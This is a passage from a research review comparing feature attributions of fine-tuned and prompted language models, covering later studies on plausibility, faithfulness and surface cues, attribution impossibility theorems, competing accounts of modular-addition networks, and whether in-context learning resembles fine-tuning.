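| None, unstable attributions | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| None, stable attributions | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

In both "none" rows, the correlation between the models falls from 0.72 to 0.42. In the first row, nearly all of the drop occurs because attributions vary more from run to run, and the two models differ little. In the second, runs of the same model agree as well as before, so the drop reflects a difference between RoBERTa and GPT-3. The published heatmaps are consistent with either explanation.

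Three runs of each model would be too few to establish such a difference. A simple test pools the runs, divides them into two equal groups in every possible way, and counts how many divisions separate the runs as clearly as the real one. Six runs allow only ten such divisions, so even a perfect separation would have a 1 in 10 chance of arising at random. Six runs of each model would allow 462 divisions, reducing that chance to 1 in 462.

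A difference that passed this test could still have little to do with prompting. The 2022 study also fine-tuned PubMedBERT and BioBERT, and computing their attributions would require no paid queries. If RoBERTa's attributions agreed no better with those of these two encoders than with GPT-3's, the difference between RoBERTa and GPT-3 would be about what we should expect from any two models with different pretraining.

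## What have later studies of fine-tuned and prompted models found?

Later researchers have separately studied parts of the 2022 comparison: the attributions of fine-tuned and prompted models, their reliance on surface cues, and their accuracy on biomedical relations. Few have compared two models' scores directly, as Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues did.

### Comparing each model with people

Zhou, Adel and colleagues (2024) ran the later study closest to the 2022 comparison, *Explaining Pre-Trained Language Models with Attribution Scores*. Their two tasks were labelling tweets as positive or negative and judging sentence pairs from SNLI, the inference dataset described earlier. In both datasets, people had highlighted the words that justify the correct answer.

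Zhou and colleagues tested three kinds of model. The first was a fine-tuned encoder (BERT or RoBERTa) with a new output layer. The second was the same encoder with a prompt. It read the tweet followed by "It was" and a blank, which it was trained to fill with "great" or "terrible". This training changed some or all of the encoder's weights, so it differs from the few-shot prompting used with GPT-3. Only the third model, the chatbot Vicuna, worked from demonstrations alone.

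One study compared prompted and fine-tuned encoders trained on sets ranging from eight examples to the full dataset. It measured plausibility, which is how well the attributions match human highlights. The prompted encoders' attributions were significantly more plausible than the fine-tuned encoders' with the two smallest training sets, but the difference was not significant with the two largest.

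One likely reason is that an encoder fine-tuned on very few examples has hardly learned the task. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2022) found in *Pathologies of Pre-trained Language Models in Few-shot Fine-tuning* that BERT reached only 60 percent accuracy on film reviews after training on nine, where guessing would give 50 percent. The words that most supported its negative labels were common words unrelated to sentiment. With about ten times as many reviews, accuracy rose to 85 percent and words like "bad" and "good" became important. RoBERTa had a similar number of examples in the 2022 comparison, but drug interactions are a harder task.

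More plausible attributions are not necessarily more faithful. Zhou and colleagues masked words in order of Shapley value and measured how much accuracy fell. By this measure, the attributions of the fine-tuned encoders were more faithful than those of the prompted encoders at every training size.

One study tested Vicuna on only 100 texts per task, with eight demonstrations. It compared Vicuna with a prompted RoBERTa-large trained on the same eight examples, not with an ordinary fine-tuned encoder. The table gives plausibility scores.

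| Method | RoBERTa, tweets | Vicuna, tweets | RoBERTa, inference | Vicuna, inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Random attributions would score about 0.44 on the tweets and 0.48 on the inference task. RoBERTa's attributions are more plausible than Vicuna's when computed from attention weights, equally plausible with Integrated Gradients, and less plausible with Shapley values.

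None of these figures measures whether two models rely on the same words. Plausibility here is average precision, which is computed by going down a model's ranking of words, noting at each human-highlighted word what share of the words so far are highlighted, and averaging these shares. Suppose people highlight four words in a ten-word sentence. One model ranks two of them first and second and the other two last, while a second model does the reverse. Both have an average precision of 0.68, but their top two words are completely different. Zhou and colleagues had the scores needed to correlate Vicuna's attributions with RoBERTa's but did not report such a correlation.

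### A tree model and three prompted models

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) directly compared four models using the same attribution method. The task was to predict whether a borrower would repay a loan, given 21 features such as income and interest rate. LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, was trained on about 317,000 loans. The other three were language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which received a description of the loan and no solved examples. LightGBM was better at ranking good loans above bad ones, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.61 to 0.67 for the language models, where 0.5 is chance.

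The researchers estimated Shapley values for 250 loans, using about 440 queries per loan. The table gives the average size of the values for five features, in percentage points of the predicted chance of repayment.

| Feature | LightGBM | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | 1.3 | 7.9 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Sub-grade | 6.2 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Interest rate | 2.2 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
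| Annual income | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Length of the loan | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

AlMarri and colleagues report values for ten features, which can be used to calculate rank correlations. Spearman's correlation between LightGBM and each language model is between −0.09 and 0.04, which is essentially no agreement. Between pairs of language models, it is 0.67 to 0.77. This looks like strong evidence that the prompted models share a way of judging loans that the trained LightGBM model lacks.

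However, much of the contrast comes from one feature, the loan's grade. The grade is a letter from A to G, and the sub-grade adds a digit, so a loan with sub-grade B3 always has grade B. LightGBM can therefore get the same information from the sub-grade alone, whereas the language models respond more to the plain letter. Leaving out the grade raises LightGBM's correlations with the language models to between 0.27 and 0.44. The combined score for grade and sub-grade is larger than the score of any other listed feature in all four models. The lender's rating thus matters most in every model, but the models differ in which version of it they use. Two models classifying a sentence about drugs could likewise differ in whether they rely more on "inhibit" or "metabolism".

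Some differences remain after allowing for this. A higher interest rate raised LightGBM's predicted chance of repayment but lowered it in all three language models. The language models' direction fits general knowledge, since lenders charge risky borrowers more. LightGBM may have already accounted for that risk through the sub-grade and learned a different relationship from the remaining variation. The ten features also seem to be those that matter most to LightGBM, and including the other eleven might change the correlations.

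AlMarri and colleagues did not measure how much the scores change with a new prompt or a retrained LightGBM. They also changed the type of model and the amount of training data at once. The study therefore can't isolate the effect of prompting, but it shows that the choice between redundant features can greatly reduce a correlation.

### Word lists that the model writes

Researchers can also ask a prompted model which words mattered, but its answer is itself generated text and may differ from the model's feature attribution. A word list written by GPT-3 is therefore a different kind of evidence from an encoder's feature attribution.

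In *SAINT* (2026), Yimam, Belay and colleagues made a similar comparison on social media posts in Amharic, English, German and Hausa. They computed Integrated Gradients for fine-tuned encoders, asked prompted models to tag the positive or negative words, and compared both with the tags of one expert per language. The encoders' attributions had F1 scores of 6 to 24 percent. The word lists from GPT-4.1-mini, prompted with three demonstrations, averaged about 40 percent.

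This gap does not show that the prompted model relied on more sensible words. Its instructions defined the tags the researchers wanted, while Integrated Gradients had no access to that definition. The scoring also favoured unbroken phrases, which attributions often split because neighbouring words can have scores of opposite sign. Some of the encoders were also poor classifiers. On English posts, three of the six trained on one language had the same F1 of 64.66, which could happen if they gave every post the same label. Yimam and colleagues caution that a language model's explanation may fit the problem without being faithful to the model.

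*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared both kinds of explanation for the same models on the sentence-inference task and a second task, inferring medical occupations from short biographies. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2 did little better than chance on the sentence-inference task. But when the researchers gave it the correct label and asked for the words that justified that label, its list matched the human highlights with an F1 of 51 percent, against 27 percent for random words. So a model can write a reasonable justification for an answer it can't reliably produce.

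Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned the models, masked the words that each method had selected, and counted how often the predicted label changed. They masked about the same number of words for every method. The table gives the results on the inference task for the best method of each kind.

| Model | Words from attributions | Words the model listed | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 53% | 40% | 33% |
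| Llama-2-7B | 61% | 55% | 45% |
| Llama-3-8B | 56% | 51% | 37% |

The attributions identified influential words better than the models' own lists did, although the lists were better than chance. The attributions and the lists performed almost equally well on the biographies.

AlMarri and colleagues found a similar mismatch in one model, Gemma. They asked all three language models whether a higher debt-to-income ratio helps or harms a loan application, and every answer was that it harms. But Gemma's Shapley values suggested that a high ratio slightly raised its predicted chance of repayment. The question was about the feature in general, not a particular loan, so Gemma's answer may simply have been the textbook one.

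### Do prompted models rely more on surface cues?

In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) fixed a major flaw in earlier comparisons by fine-tuning and prompting the same models. They used seven models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters from OPT, a family of text generators with openly available weights. Each model got 16 examples, either as training data or as demonstrations in the prompt.

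They then tested the models on sentence pairs in which word overlap is a misleading cue. In an invented example, "The nurse thanked the doctor" is followed by "The doctor thanked the nurse". The sentences use the same words, but the second does not follow from the first, so a model that predicts entailment from word overlap will get such pairs wrong. The table shows how many percentage points higher the fine-tuned model's average accuracy was on these pairs. RTE and MNLI are the datasets the 16 examples came from.

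| Fine-tuned model | Prompted model | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 2.7 billion | 3 | 1 |
| 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 12 | 9 |
| 13 billion | 13 billion | 11 | 8 |
| 30 billion | 30 billion | −2 | 0 |
| 350 million | 30 billion | −9 | −7 |

At equal size, fine-tuning did as well as prompting or better, except with the largest model, where it scored two points lower. The last row resembles earlier studies that compared a small fine-tuned encoder with a much larger prompted model. Prompting's apparent advantage in robustness there disappears when both models have 30 billion parameters. Mosbach and colleagues found much the same with the Pythia family of models.

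Si and colleagues compared RoBERTa-large with GPT-3 and found GPT-3 more robust to misleading cues. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion about the same two models. Si and colleagues had fine-tuned RoBERTa on full datasets and used different tasks, so both results can be right, but at least one of them must not generalize to prompting and fine-tuning as a whole.

A weakness of the experiment by Mosbach and colleagues is that low accuracy on the misleading pairs has more than one explanation. If half of the pairs are true inferences, a model that relies only on word overlap scores 50 percent, and so does one that answers at random. Most of the prompted models scored close to what they would have by always giving the more common answer. Some may not have been using any consistent strategy, so the advantage of fine-tuning at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters need not mean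 that the fine-tuned models relied less on overlap. Accuracy also varied widely with the choice of the 16 examples.

Model size seems to matter more consistently. With more training data, the larger fine-tuned models improved on the misleading pairs, but the smallest stayed poor. RoBERTa-large is about as big as the second-smallest OPT model, so these results give little reason to expect it to resist surface cues after training on 100 examples. Chen and colleagues also concluded from Shapley values that BERT and RoBERTa learn shallow patterns when fine-tuned on few examples, including treating word overlap as a sign that one sentence follows from another.

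### Planting two rules in the demonstrations

Researchers can also build a surface cue into the demonstrations and test whether a model uses it. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts in which nearly all demonstrations fit two different rules. In one task, the label could depend on whether the sentence contained an adjective or on whether it was in title case. Only one demonstration showed which rule was correct.

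Without the decisive demonstration, Gemma-2-2B followed the adjective rule about 69 percent of the time and the capitalisation rule about 31 percent. In another task, the label could depend on either the verb's form or whether the sentence began with "The", and the model followed the verb 98 percent of the time. A model therefore does not always use an easily visible cue, even when it appears in every demonstration.

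Ye and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on each task to make sure they could solve it, so these results do not describe ordinary few-shot prompting. They suggest a useful test for the drug data, in which all demonstrations labelled "mechanism" would contain "inhibit" and all those labelled "none" would lack it. The test sentences would include "none" pairs with "inhibit" and "mechanism" pairs without it. Training RoBERTa on examples with the same pattern would allow a direct comparison, although RoBERTa would need more than five examples.

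### Scoring the demonstrations

Ye and colleagues designed their prompts mainly to test attribution methods. They knew which demonstration was decisive, so they could check whether a method gave it the highest score. With ten demonstrations, a random choice would be right 10 percent of the time. Removing each demonstration in turn worked best overall but still often failed. The table shows this method's results for Gemma-2-2B, along with the model's accuracy without the decisive demonstration.

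| Task | Accuracy without it, when the first rule is correct | Accuracy without it, when the second rule is correct | Decisive demonstration ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the string or odd one out | 98% | 0.5% | 56% |
| Add or multiply | 34.5% | 65.5% | 92% |
| Verb form or first word | 98% | 2% | 50% |
| Adjective or capitals | 68.5% | 31.5% | 51% |

On the verb task, the method succeeds about half the time because Gemma uses the verb rule by default. That rule is correct in half of the questions, and in those, removing the decisive demonstration hardly changes the answer, so the demonstration gets a low score. Gemma has a weaker default in the task of adding or multiplying letters, and the method nearly always succeeds there. Defaults don't fully explain the results, though, because the method does badly on the adjective task even though Gemma's preference there is moderate.

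Among the gradient methods, Integrated Gradients did worst on every task, and plain gradients usually did best. Gradient methods also tended to do worse on larger models, so one that works on a small open model may fail on a model closer in size to GPT-3. Ye and colleagues did not test LIME or Shapley values.

*Towards Understanding In-Context Learning with Contrastive Demonstrations and Saliency Maps* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) computed attribution scores for the words and labels of demonstrations in a film-review task. When the researchers swapped the positive and negative labels in four demonstrations, the average score of those labels fell for all 20 test reviews in GPT-2, a small predecessor of GPT-3. In text-davinci-002, a later GPT-3 model, it rose for 16 of the 20, but the increase was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the models differ, because the researchers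 used Integrated Gradients on GPT-2 and LIME on text-davinci-002. To save money, they also ran LIME with only five altered texts per review, far too few to give reliable scores to 20 words.

Their accuracy results are clearer. With eight swapped labels, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell to 17 percent, so the model mostly followed the swapped labels. Replacing the emotional words in the demonstrations with neutral ones affected accuracy much less.

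Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues kept GPT-3's demonstrations fixed and scored only the test sentence. This makes the scores reasonably comparable to RoBERTa's, since RoBERTa's input contains no training examples, but it omits what the demonstrations contribute. A model's label may hardly depend on the test sentence. When Fayyaz and colleagues masked every word of the sentence pair, the labels of Mistral and Llama-2, before fine-tuning, changed less than 3 percent of the time. Those models relied mainly on the instructions. The same test changed 70 percent of Llama-3's labels and 89 percent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's, so the problem depends heavily on the model. If GPT-3 labeled a pair "mechanism" largely because of its prompt, the effects of single words would have been small, and dividing by the largest score would have hidden this.

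Demonstrations can also change how a word in the test sentence affects the prediction. For example, "inhibit" may support the mechanism label only because a demonstration with that label contains the same word. One can check this by measuring the interaction between the word and the demonstration, as one would between two words, using the log-odds of mechanism against none. A large positive value would suggest that GPT-3 was matching the test sentence to that demonstration. Measuring every such interaction takes 66 queries with five demonstrations and ten removable words.

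Removing a demonstration also changes the mix of labels in the prompt, which can shift the answer for any sentence. That shift is the same whether or not the test word is present, so it cancels out of the interaction but remains in the demonstration's own score. One can control for it by removing the same demonstration from prompts with unrelated test sentences and subtracting the average effect.

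### The none class in newer models

Models newer than GPT-3 still predict relations for pairs labelled "none", as Yang and colleagues found with Qwen2.5 on the DDI data. The evidence on other models is less direct.

Brokman, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for End-to-End Zero-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with LLMs*, tested GPT-4 Turbo and the reasoning model o1 on DDI and on ChemProt, a dataset of relations between chemicals and proteins. Their task was harder than the 2022 one because the models were given no demonstrations and had to find the drugs, chemicals and proteins themselves.

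| Model | F1 on DDI | F1 on ChemProt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30.4 | 24.3 |
| o1 | 35.8 | 26.5 |

On both datasets, GPT-4 Turbo had higher recall than precision, which fits a tendency to report too many relations. o1 had higher precision than recall on both, so prompting doesn't seem to inevitably cause this tendency. But precision also falls when a model gets a name or a relation type wrong, so these figures don't give the error rate on pairs labeled "none".

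In the most recent of these studies, *Few-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models*, Mraz, Curk and Zupan (2026) gave models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 families abstracts about genes, diseases and chemicals, with definitions of each relation and a few examples. In one version of the task, the model judged one pair of entities at a time and could answer "None". In the other, it listed all relations among several entities at once. Judging pairs separately gave higher recall but lower precision than listing relations together.

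Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues also asked GPT-3 about one pair at a time. This format could have contributed to GPT-3's errors on the none class, because a question about one pair may suggest that a relation exists, and an abstract with many pairs gives the model many chances to predict a relation that isn't there. However, the RoBERTa classifier also classified pairs separately, so the format alone would not explain why GPT-3 did worse.

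The best prompted model reached an F1 of 0.44 over all relations, compared with 0.56 for a fine-tuned system based on PubMedBERT. Most of the gap came from one vaguely defined label, "Association", which annotators used when the text gave no clear mechanism. On that label, Gemma's F1 was 0.27 when judging single pairs, and PubMedBERT's was 0.54. The prompted models often chose a more specific relation instead. Mraz and colleagues describe this as reading too much into the evidence, but add that some of these answers were defensible. In one abstract, for example, one molecule was "found to bind" to another, but the official label is "Association".

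When every relation type counted equally, the best prompted models scored 0.45 and the fine-tuned encoder scored 0.38, because the prompted models did better on several rare types. The encoder had learned how the annotators applied the vague label, while the prompted models had only its definition and a few examples. A similar gap could affect the none class wherever the annotation rules differ from a plain reading of the text.

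Neither Brokman and colleagues nor Mraz and colleagues report a separate error rate for none pairs, and both tested models weaker than the best available in December 2026. GPT-3's error rate on none pairs is therefore a poor estimate for current models, whose rate on the DDI data has not yet been measured.

### Can anyone still query davinci?

OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date for davinci, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Later researchers used the last two, so nobody can rerun those experiments through OpenAI's API either.

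OpenAI had announced that after that date, requests for "davinci" would automatically go to a new model, davinci-002. A researcher who reran the 2022 scripts in 2024 could therefore have received answers from the replacement without noticing. OpenAI then scheduled davinci-002 for shutdown on 28 September 2026, and by mid-November it was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming retirements. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated access to retired models, but does not say whether this includes davinci.

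OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning. New customers lost access in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new training after 6 January 2027. This makes it harder to fine-tune and prompt the same OpenAI model, as Mosbach and colleagues did with OPT.

An open model is a better choice than GPT-3 for a new comparison. Mosbach and colleagues mention OPT-175B, which has as many parameters as GPT-3, but they lacked the computing power to run it. With its weights, researchers could prompt and fine-tune the same model and compute both gradients and removal scores. In the OPT experiments, LoRA worked about as well as changing every weight, so using it would reduce the computing resources needed. The prompted and fine-tuned versions would also have the same size and pretraining, unlike GPT-3 and RoBERTa.

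## Do matching attributions mean a shared mechanism?

Suppose someone repeats the 2022 comparison with an open model and finds that its attributions correlate with RoBERTa's as closely as two trainings of RoBERTa correlate with each other. It would be tempting to conclude that the two models share a mechanism, meaning the internal computation that leads from the sentence to the label. That conclusion needs three premises:

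1. The attributions are faithful, so they reflect what each model's output depends on.
2. The models agree more closely than the task would force any two accurate models to agree.
3. Models that depend on the same inputs perform the same computation.

The third premise is false as a general rule. The other two hold for some methods and some sentences.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Matching scores don't guarantee that two models respond to the same words. The table gives invented probabilities that two models assign to the mechanism label when "inhibit" and "metabolism" are present or missing.

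| Words present | Model that uses both words | Model that ignores "inhibit" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "inhibit" only | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "metabolism" only | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the model that uses both words, adding "inhibit" first lowers the probability by 0.3, and adding it second raises the probability by 0.3. These effects cancel, so the Shapley value of "inhibit" is 0. The Shapley value of "metabolism" is 0.3. The other model has the same two values. But removing "inhibit" from the full sentence lowers the probability to 0.6 in the first model and has no effect in the second.

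Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a much more general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, covering methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the example and its average output on a baseline. It is linear if, for any model that is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

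The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output would respond if one feature changed a little, for example whether it would rise or fall. The user looks at the feature's score and decides between two possible behaviours. Call the share of correct decisions in the worst case for one behaviour the specificity, and for the other the sensitivity. Then, whatever rule the user applies to the score,

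$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A user who ignores the model and tosses a coin does equally well.

Suppose two models each take a single feature $x$, with a current value of 0.5 and a baseline of 0. The first computes $f(x) = x$. The second rises from 0 to 0.7 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.3, then falls with a slope of −1, so it also outputs 0.5 at $x = 0.5$. Completeness requires a score of 0.5 for both, yet a small increase in $x$ raises the first output and lowers the second. The score depends on how the model behaves between the baseline and 0.5, but the user asked only about its behaviour near 0.5.

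The theorem assumes that the features are continuous or take more than a few distinct values, that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the possible models include functions made of a few straight pieces, as neural networks do. It is also a worst-case result, so attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks on five tabular and three image datasets. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of the experiments.

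These conditions don't clearly fit the drug sentences, because a word there is either present or missing and has no small neighbourhood. They fit Integrated Gradients on RoBERTa's embeddings better, since embeddings are continuous. LIME doesn't satisfy completeness, so the theorem doesn't cover it. In the experiments, LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on tabular data but not on images. But that version of LIME made small random changes to numbers, so its results are little evidence of how LIME performs when it removes words from a sentence.

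The theorem doesn't rule out every way of learning about a model. Plain gradients give the right answer about sufficiently small changes, and any method is reliable if the model is known to be linear. One can also query the model directly instead of relying on attribution scores. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries are enough to find out, with over 90 percent sensitivity and no false alarms, whether a fairly smooth model responds to small changes in ten features. Testing whether removing the single word "inhibit" changes the label takes only two queries per model.

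### Agreement that the task forces

The correct label for the invented sentence "In elderly patients with renal disease, avoid A with B" is advice, and it depends on the word "avoid". If a filler replaces that word, the sentence no longer recommends anything. A model that classifies both versions correctly must lose confidence in advice when "avoid" is replaced, while replacing "elderly" or "renal" should have little effect. All such models will have one high score and seven low ones, so their attributions will correlate strongly whether they parse the sentence or look words up in a list.

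A model can classify the intact sentence correctly without producing this pattern. For example, a model that answers "advice" by default would also be right, but it might give "avoid" a score of zero. So even here, matching attributions rule out some mechanisms, though they don't distinguish between the ones we would like to tell apart.

How strongly a match supports a shared mechanism depends on how likely the match would be without one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the attributions of two models match on the "avoid" sentence with a probability of 0.95 if they share a mechanism and 0.90 if they don't. A match then multiplies the odds of a shared mechanism by only 0.95/0.90, or 1.06. On a sentence with several adequate cues, the two probabilities might be 0.8 and 0.3, and a match would multiply the odds by 2.7. Matches are therefore more informative on sentences where accurate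 models could reasonably rely on different words. They are also informative where both models make the same mistake because of the same irrelevant word, since accuracy doesn't require relying on that word.

One could train a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word and ignores word order, using the same 100 labelled examples as RoBERTa. Because its mechanism is known, this classifier would provide a baseline for interpreting the agreement between RoBERTa and GPT-3. If RoBERTa's attributions agree no better with GPT-3's than with the classifier's, there is no reason to conclude that the two language models process the sentence in the same way.

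### Why attributions can't see the computation

Even perfectly faithful scores do not support the third premise. Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input, however differently they work inside. They require attribution methods to satisfy implementation invariance, meaning that functionally equivalent networks always get identical attributions.

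A network often has more weights than it needs, so two quite different settings of the weights can produce the same function. If attributions are supposed to assign credit for the output to the inputs, they shouldn't depend on which setting training happened to find.

Gradients and Integrated Gradients satisfy the requirement, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP, the family of Shapley-value methods, among those that also do. Leave-one-out scores satisfy it because they use only outputs, and so does LIME if it removes the same words from both models' inputs. Suppose one program scans a sentence from left to right and stops at the first cue for the mechanism label, while another counts all the cues and checks whether the total is above zero. They return the same answer for every text, so all of these methods give them the same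 scores, and more sampling would not reveal the difference.

Layer-wise relevance propagation and a related method, DeepLift, violate the requirement. Their scores may change with irrelevant details of the implementation, so the violation doesn't mean they detect mechanisms. Bogaert and colleagues used relevance propagation for their retraining baseline, so some of the disagreement they found could come from internal differences that don't affect behaviour.

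Information is therefore lost twice. Many mechanisms can produce one input–output function, and many functions can produce one list of scores.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition is the standard example of a task that networks can learn to solve in more than one way. It works like a clock, so 10 o'clock plus 3 hours is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers from 0 to 58, starting again from 0 after 58, and described two algorithms that such networks appeared to learn.

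The Clock and Pizza algorithms both place each number on a circle. On an ordinary clock face, 10 sits at 300 degrees and 3 at 90 degrees. To add 10 and 3, the Clock algorithm adds the angles, which gives 390 degrees, or 30 degrees after a full turn, the position of 1. The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two positions, which lies at an angle of 15 degrees, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. Doubling that angle gives 30 degrees, so the answer is again 1.

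The Pizza algorithm has trouble with pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock, for example, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, which has no angle. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. Networks compensate by using several circles on which different pairs are opposite. The Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined was right 32.8 percent of the time when they removed all but one circle, and 91.4 percent of the time when they kept three.

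The usual attributions could not distinguish between algorithms here. If either number is missing, all 59 answers are equally likely, so a well-calibrated network's probability for the right answer drops from about 1 to 1/59. By symmetry, each number has a Shapley value of about 0.49. The Clock, the Pizza and a table of all 3,481 sums would all give these values, because the task determines them whichever algorithm is used.

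The two networks are not functionally equivalent, though. They give the same labels but different scores to the possible answers before the softmax. If $w$ is the angular step between neighbouring numbers, the score of answer $c$ for the sum of $a$ and $b$ is

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor makes the Pizza network less confident about numbers that are nearly opposite. The networks' gradients also differ. Zhong and colleagues compared the gradient for the first number with the gradient for the second, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.99 in the Pizza network and 0.33 in the Clock network. Because the two networks compute different functions, a detailed enough study of outputs and gradients distinguished them where labels and word scores could not.

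### Rival accounts of the same network

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later analyzed the same two trained networks in *On the geometry and topology of representations* and concluded that both implement one algorithm. They grouped all the neurons that respond to the same frequency, rather than examining neurons one at a time, and studied the shape that the group's activity traces out over all pairs of numbers. In both networks the shape was a flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99 percent of the variation. Adding the two positions, as the Pizza algorithm does, produces this pattern. They say the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in the networks they studied.

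*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds one algorithm in both, at a more abstract level. It says that, "despite their low level differences", both approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, a way of identifying a number from its remainders under several divisors.

The disagreement is mostly about the Clock network. The earlier evidence for the Pizza network is strong. After isolating a circle, Zhong and colleagues found that the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in that network's outputs, while the Clock formula explained about 75 percent. The new analysis shows that the Clock network's early layer looks much like the Pizza network's, but the measured difference in outputs remains. The two networks may therefore share a representation and still use it somewhat differently later on.

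There are thus three accounts of how these networks add, and all are consistent with their correct sums. This is a serious objection to any claim that two models share a mechanism. If experts with full access to a one-layer network can disagree about how it adds two numbers, an account of how RoBERTa reads "like other quinolones" will hardly be the only one possible. But the accounts don't all conflict. Two networks can follow the same abstract procedure and carry out its steps differently, just as two people can both do long division with different notation. We therefore can't say whether two models share a mechanism without specifying the level of detail. A useful claim would include that level, as in "both models represent which drug the verb acts on, and their labels depend on that representation", along with a result that would prove the claim wrong.

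### What follows when the scores differ

Different attributions support a firmer conclusion than matching ones. If an exact method that uses only outputs gives two models different scores for the same quantity, their outputs must differ on at least one version of the sentence, but matching scores don't guarantee that their outputs are the same on every version.

The conclusion is also quite weak, because it leaves open where the models differ. They may differ only on texts with most of the words missing, which no user would submit, or only in general confidence. Suppose "inhibit" adds 2 to the log-odds of mechanism in both models, but the log-odds start at 0 in one and at 2 in the other. The word's score on the probability scale is then nearly four times as large in the first model. Scores in log-odds avoid this effect of the starting point.

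With approximate methods, even the weak conclusion can fail, because attributions can differ for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning or prompting. LIME's random sampling alone can produce a difference, and so can the choice of filler or ordinary variation between runs.

Removing or replacing "e.g." would test more directly whether RoBERTa depends on the word and GPT-3 does not. If so, RoBERTa's log-odds of "none" should change clearly, while GPT-3's should stay about the same. This result would need to hold with new seeds, new demonstrations and a replacement that keeps the sentence natural before we could conclude that the models respond to different inputs.

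Two models with different attributions could still perform the same kind of computation. Two classifiers that add up word weights have the same mechanism even if one learned high weights for "inhibit" and "increase" and the other for "metabolism" and "levels". Their attributions would differ on many sentences, much as the two German translation classifiers relied on different place names. So different attributions don't establish different mechanisms in the sense most people mean, and establishing that requires examining the models' internal computations.

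### Does prompting work like fine-tuning?

Outsiders never had access to GPT-3's internals, but researchers have compared prompting and fine-tuning inside smaller models. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) makes the strongest claim, that the two are nearly the same process, and describes few-shot prompting as implicit fine-tuning.

Their argument starts from attention. To process a token, an attention layer computes a query vector $q$ for it, compares $q$ with a key vector for each token it can see, and uses the results to weight those tokens' value vectors. Write $x'_i$ for the vector of demonstration token $i$, and $W_K$ and $W_V$ for the matrices that turn vectors into keys and values. If one leaves out the softmax that normally rescales the weights, the layer's output is

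$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i (W_V x'_i)(W_K x'_i)^\top\Big)\,q$$

where $W_0$ covers everything that is there without demonstrations. The sum acts like a change to the weights $W_0$. Gradient descent, the procedure behind fine-tuning, also changes a weight matrix by adding up products of two vectors, one pair for each training input. On this view, reading the demonstrations has the same form as training on them.

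Dai and colleagues tested the idea on two GPT-style models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and six classification datasets. In one test, they checked whether prompting and fine-tuning weight the training examples similarly. For prompting, they took the attention from the end of the test input to each demonstration token. A fine-tuned model's input doesn't include the training examples at test time, so as a substitute they recorded the query vectors of the training tokens and multiplied them with the query vector of the test input. They then compared the two rankings of tokens.

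| Model | Kendall correlation, prompting and fine-tuning | With random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 0.193 | 0.000 |
| 2.7 billion parameters | 0.214 | 0.000 |

A Kendall correlation of 0.193 shows a real but modest similarity, with about 60 percent of token pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance. Random weights are also an easy baseline to beat. Both rankings come from comparing the same test input with the same tokens in almost the same network, so some agreement seems likely even if prompting and fine-tuning have little in common.

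The fine-tuning was also unusual, because it changed only the key and value matrices and used each example once, in the order of the prompt. This made the comparison fairer in theory but produced weak classifiers. On one set of film reviews, the smaller model reached 73.9 percent accuracy after fine-tuning and 92.7 percent with prompting.

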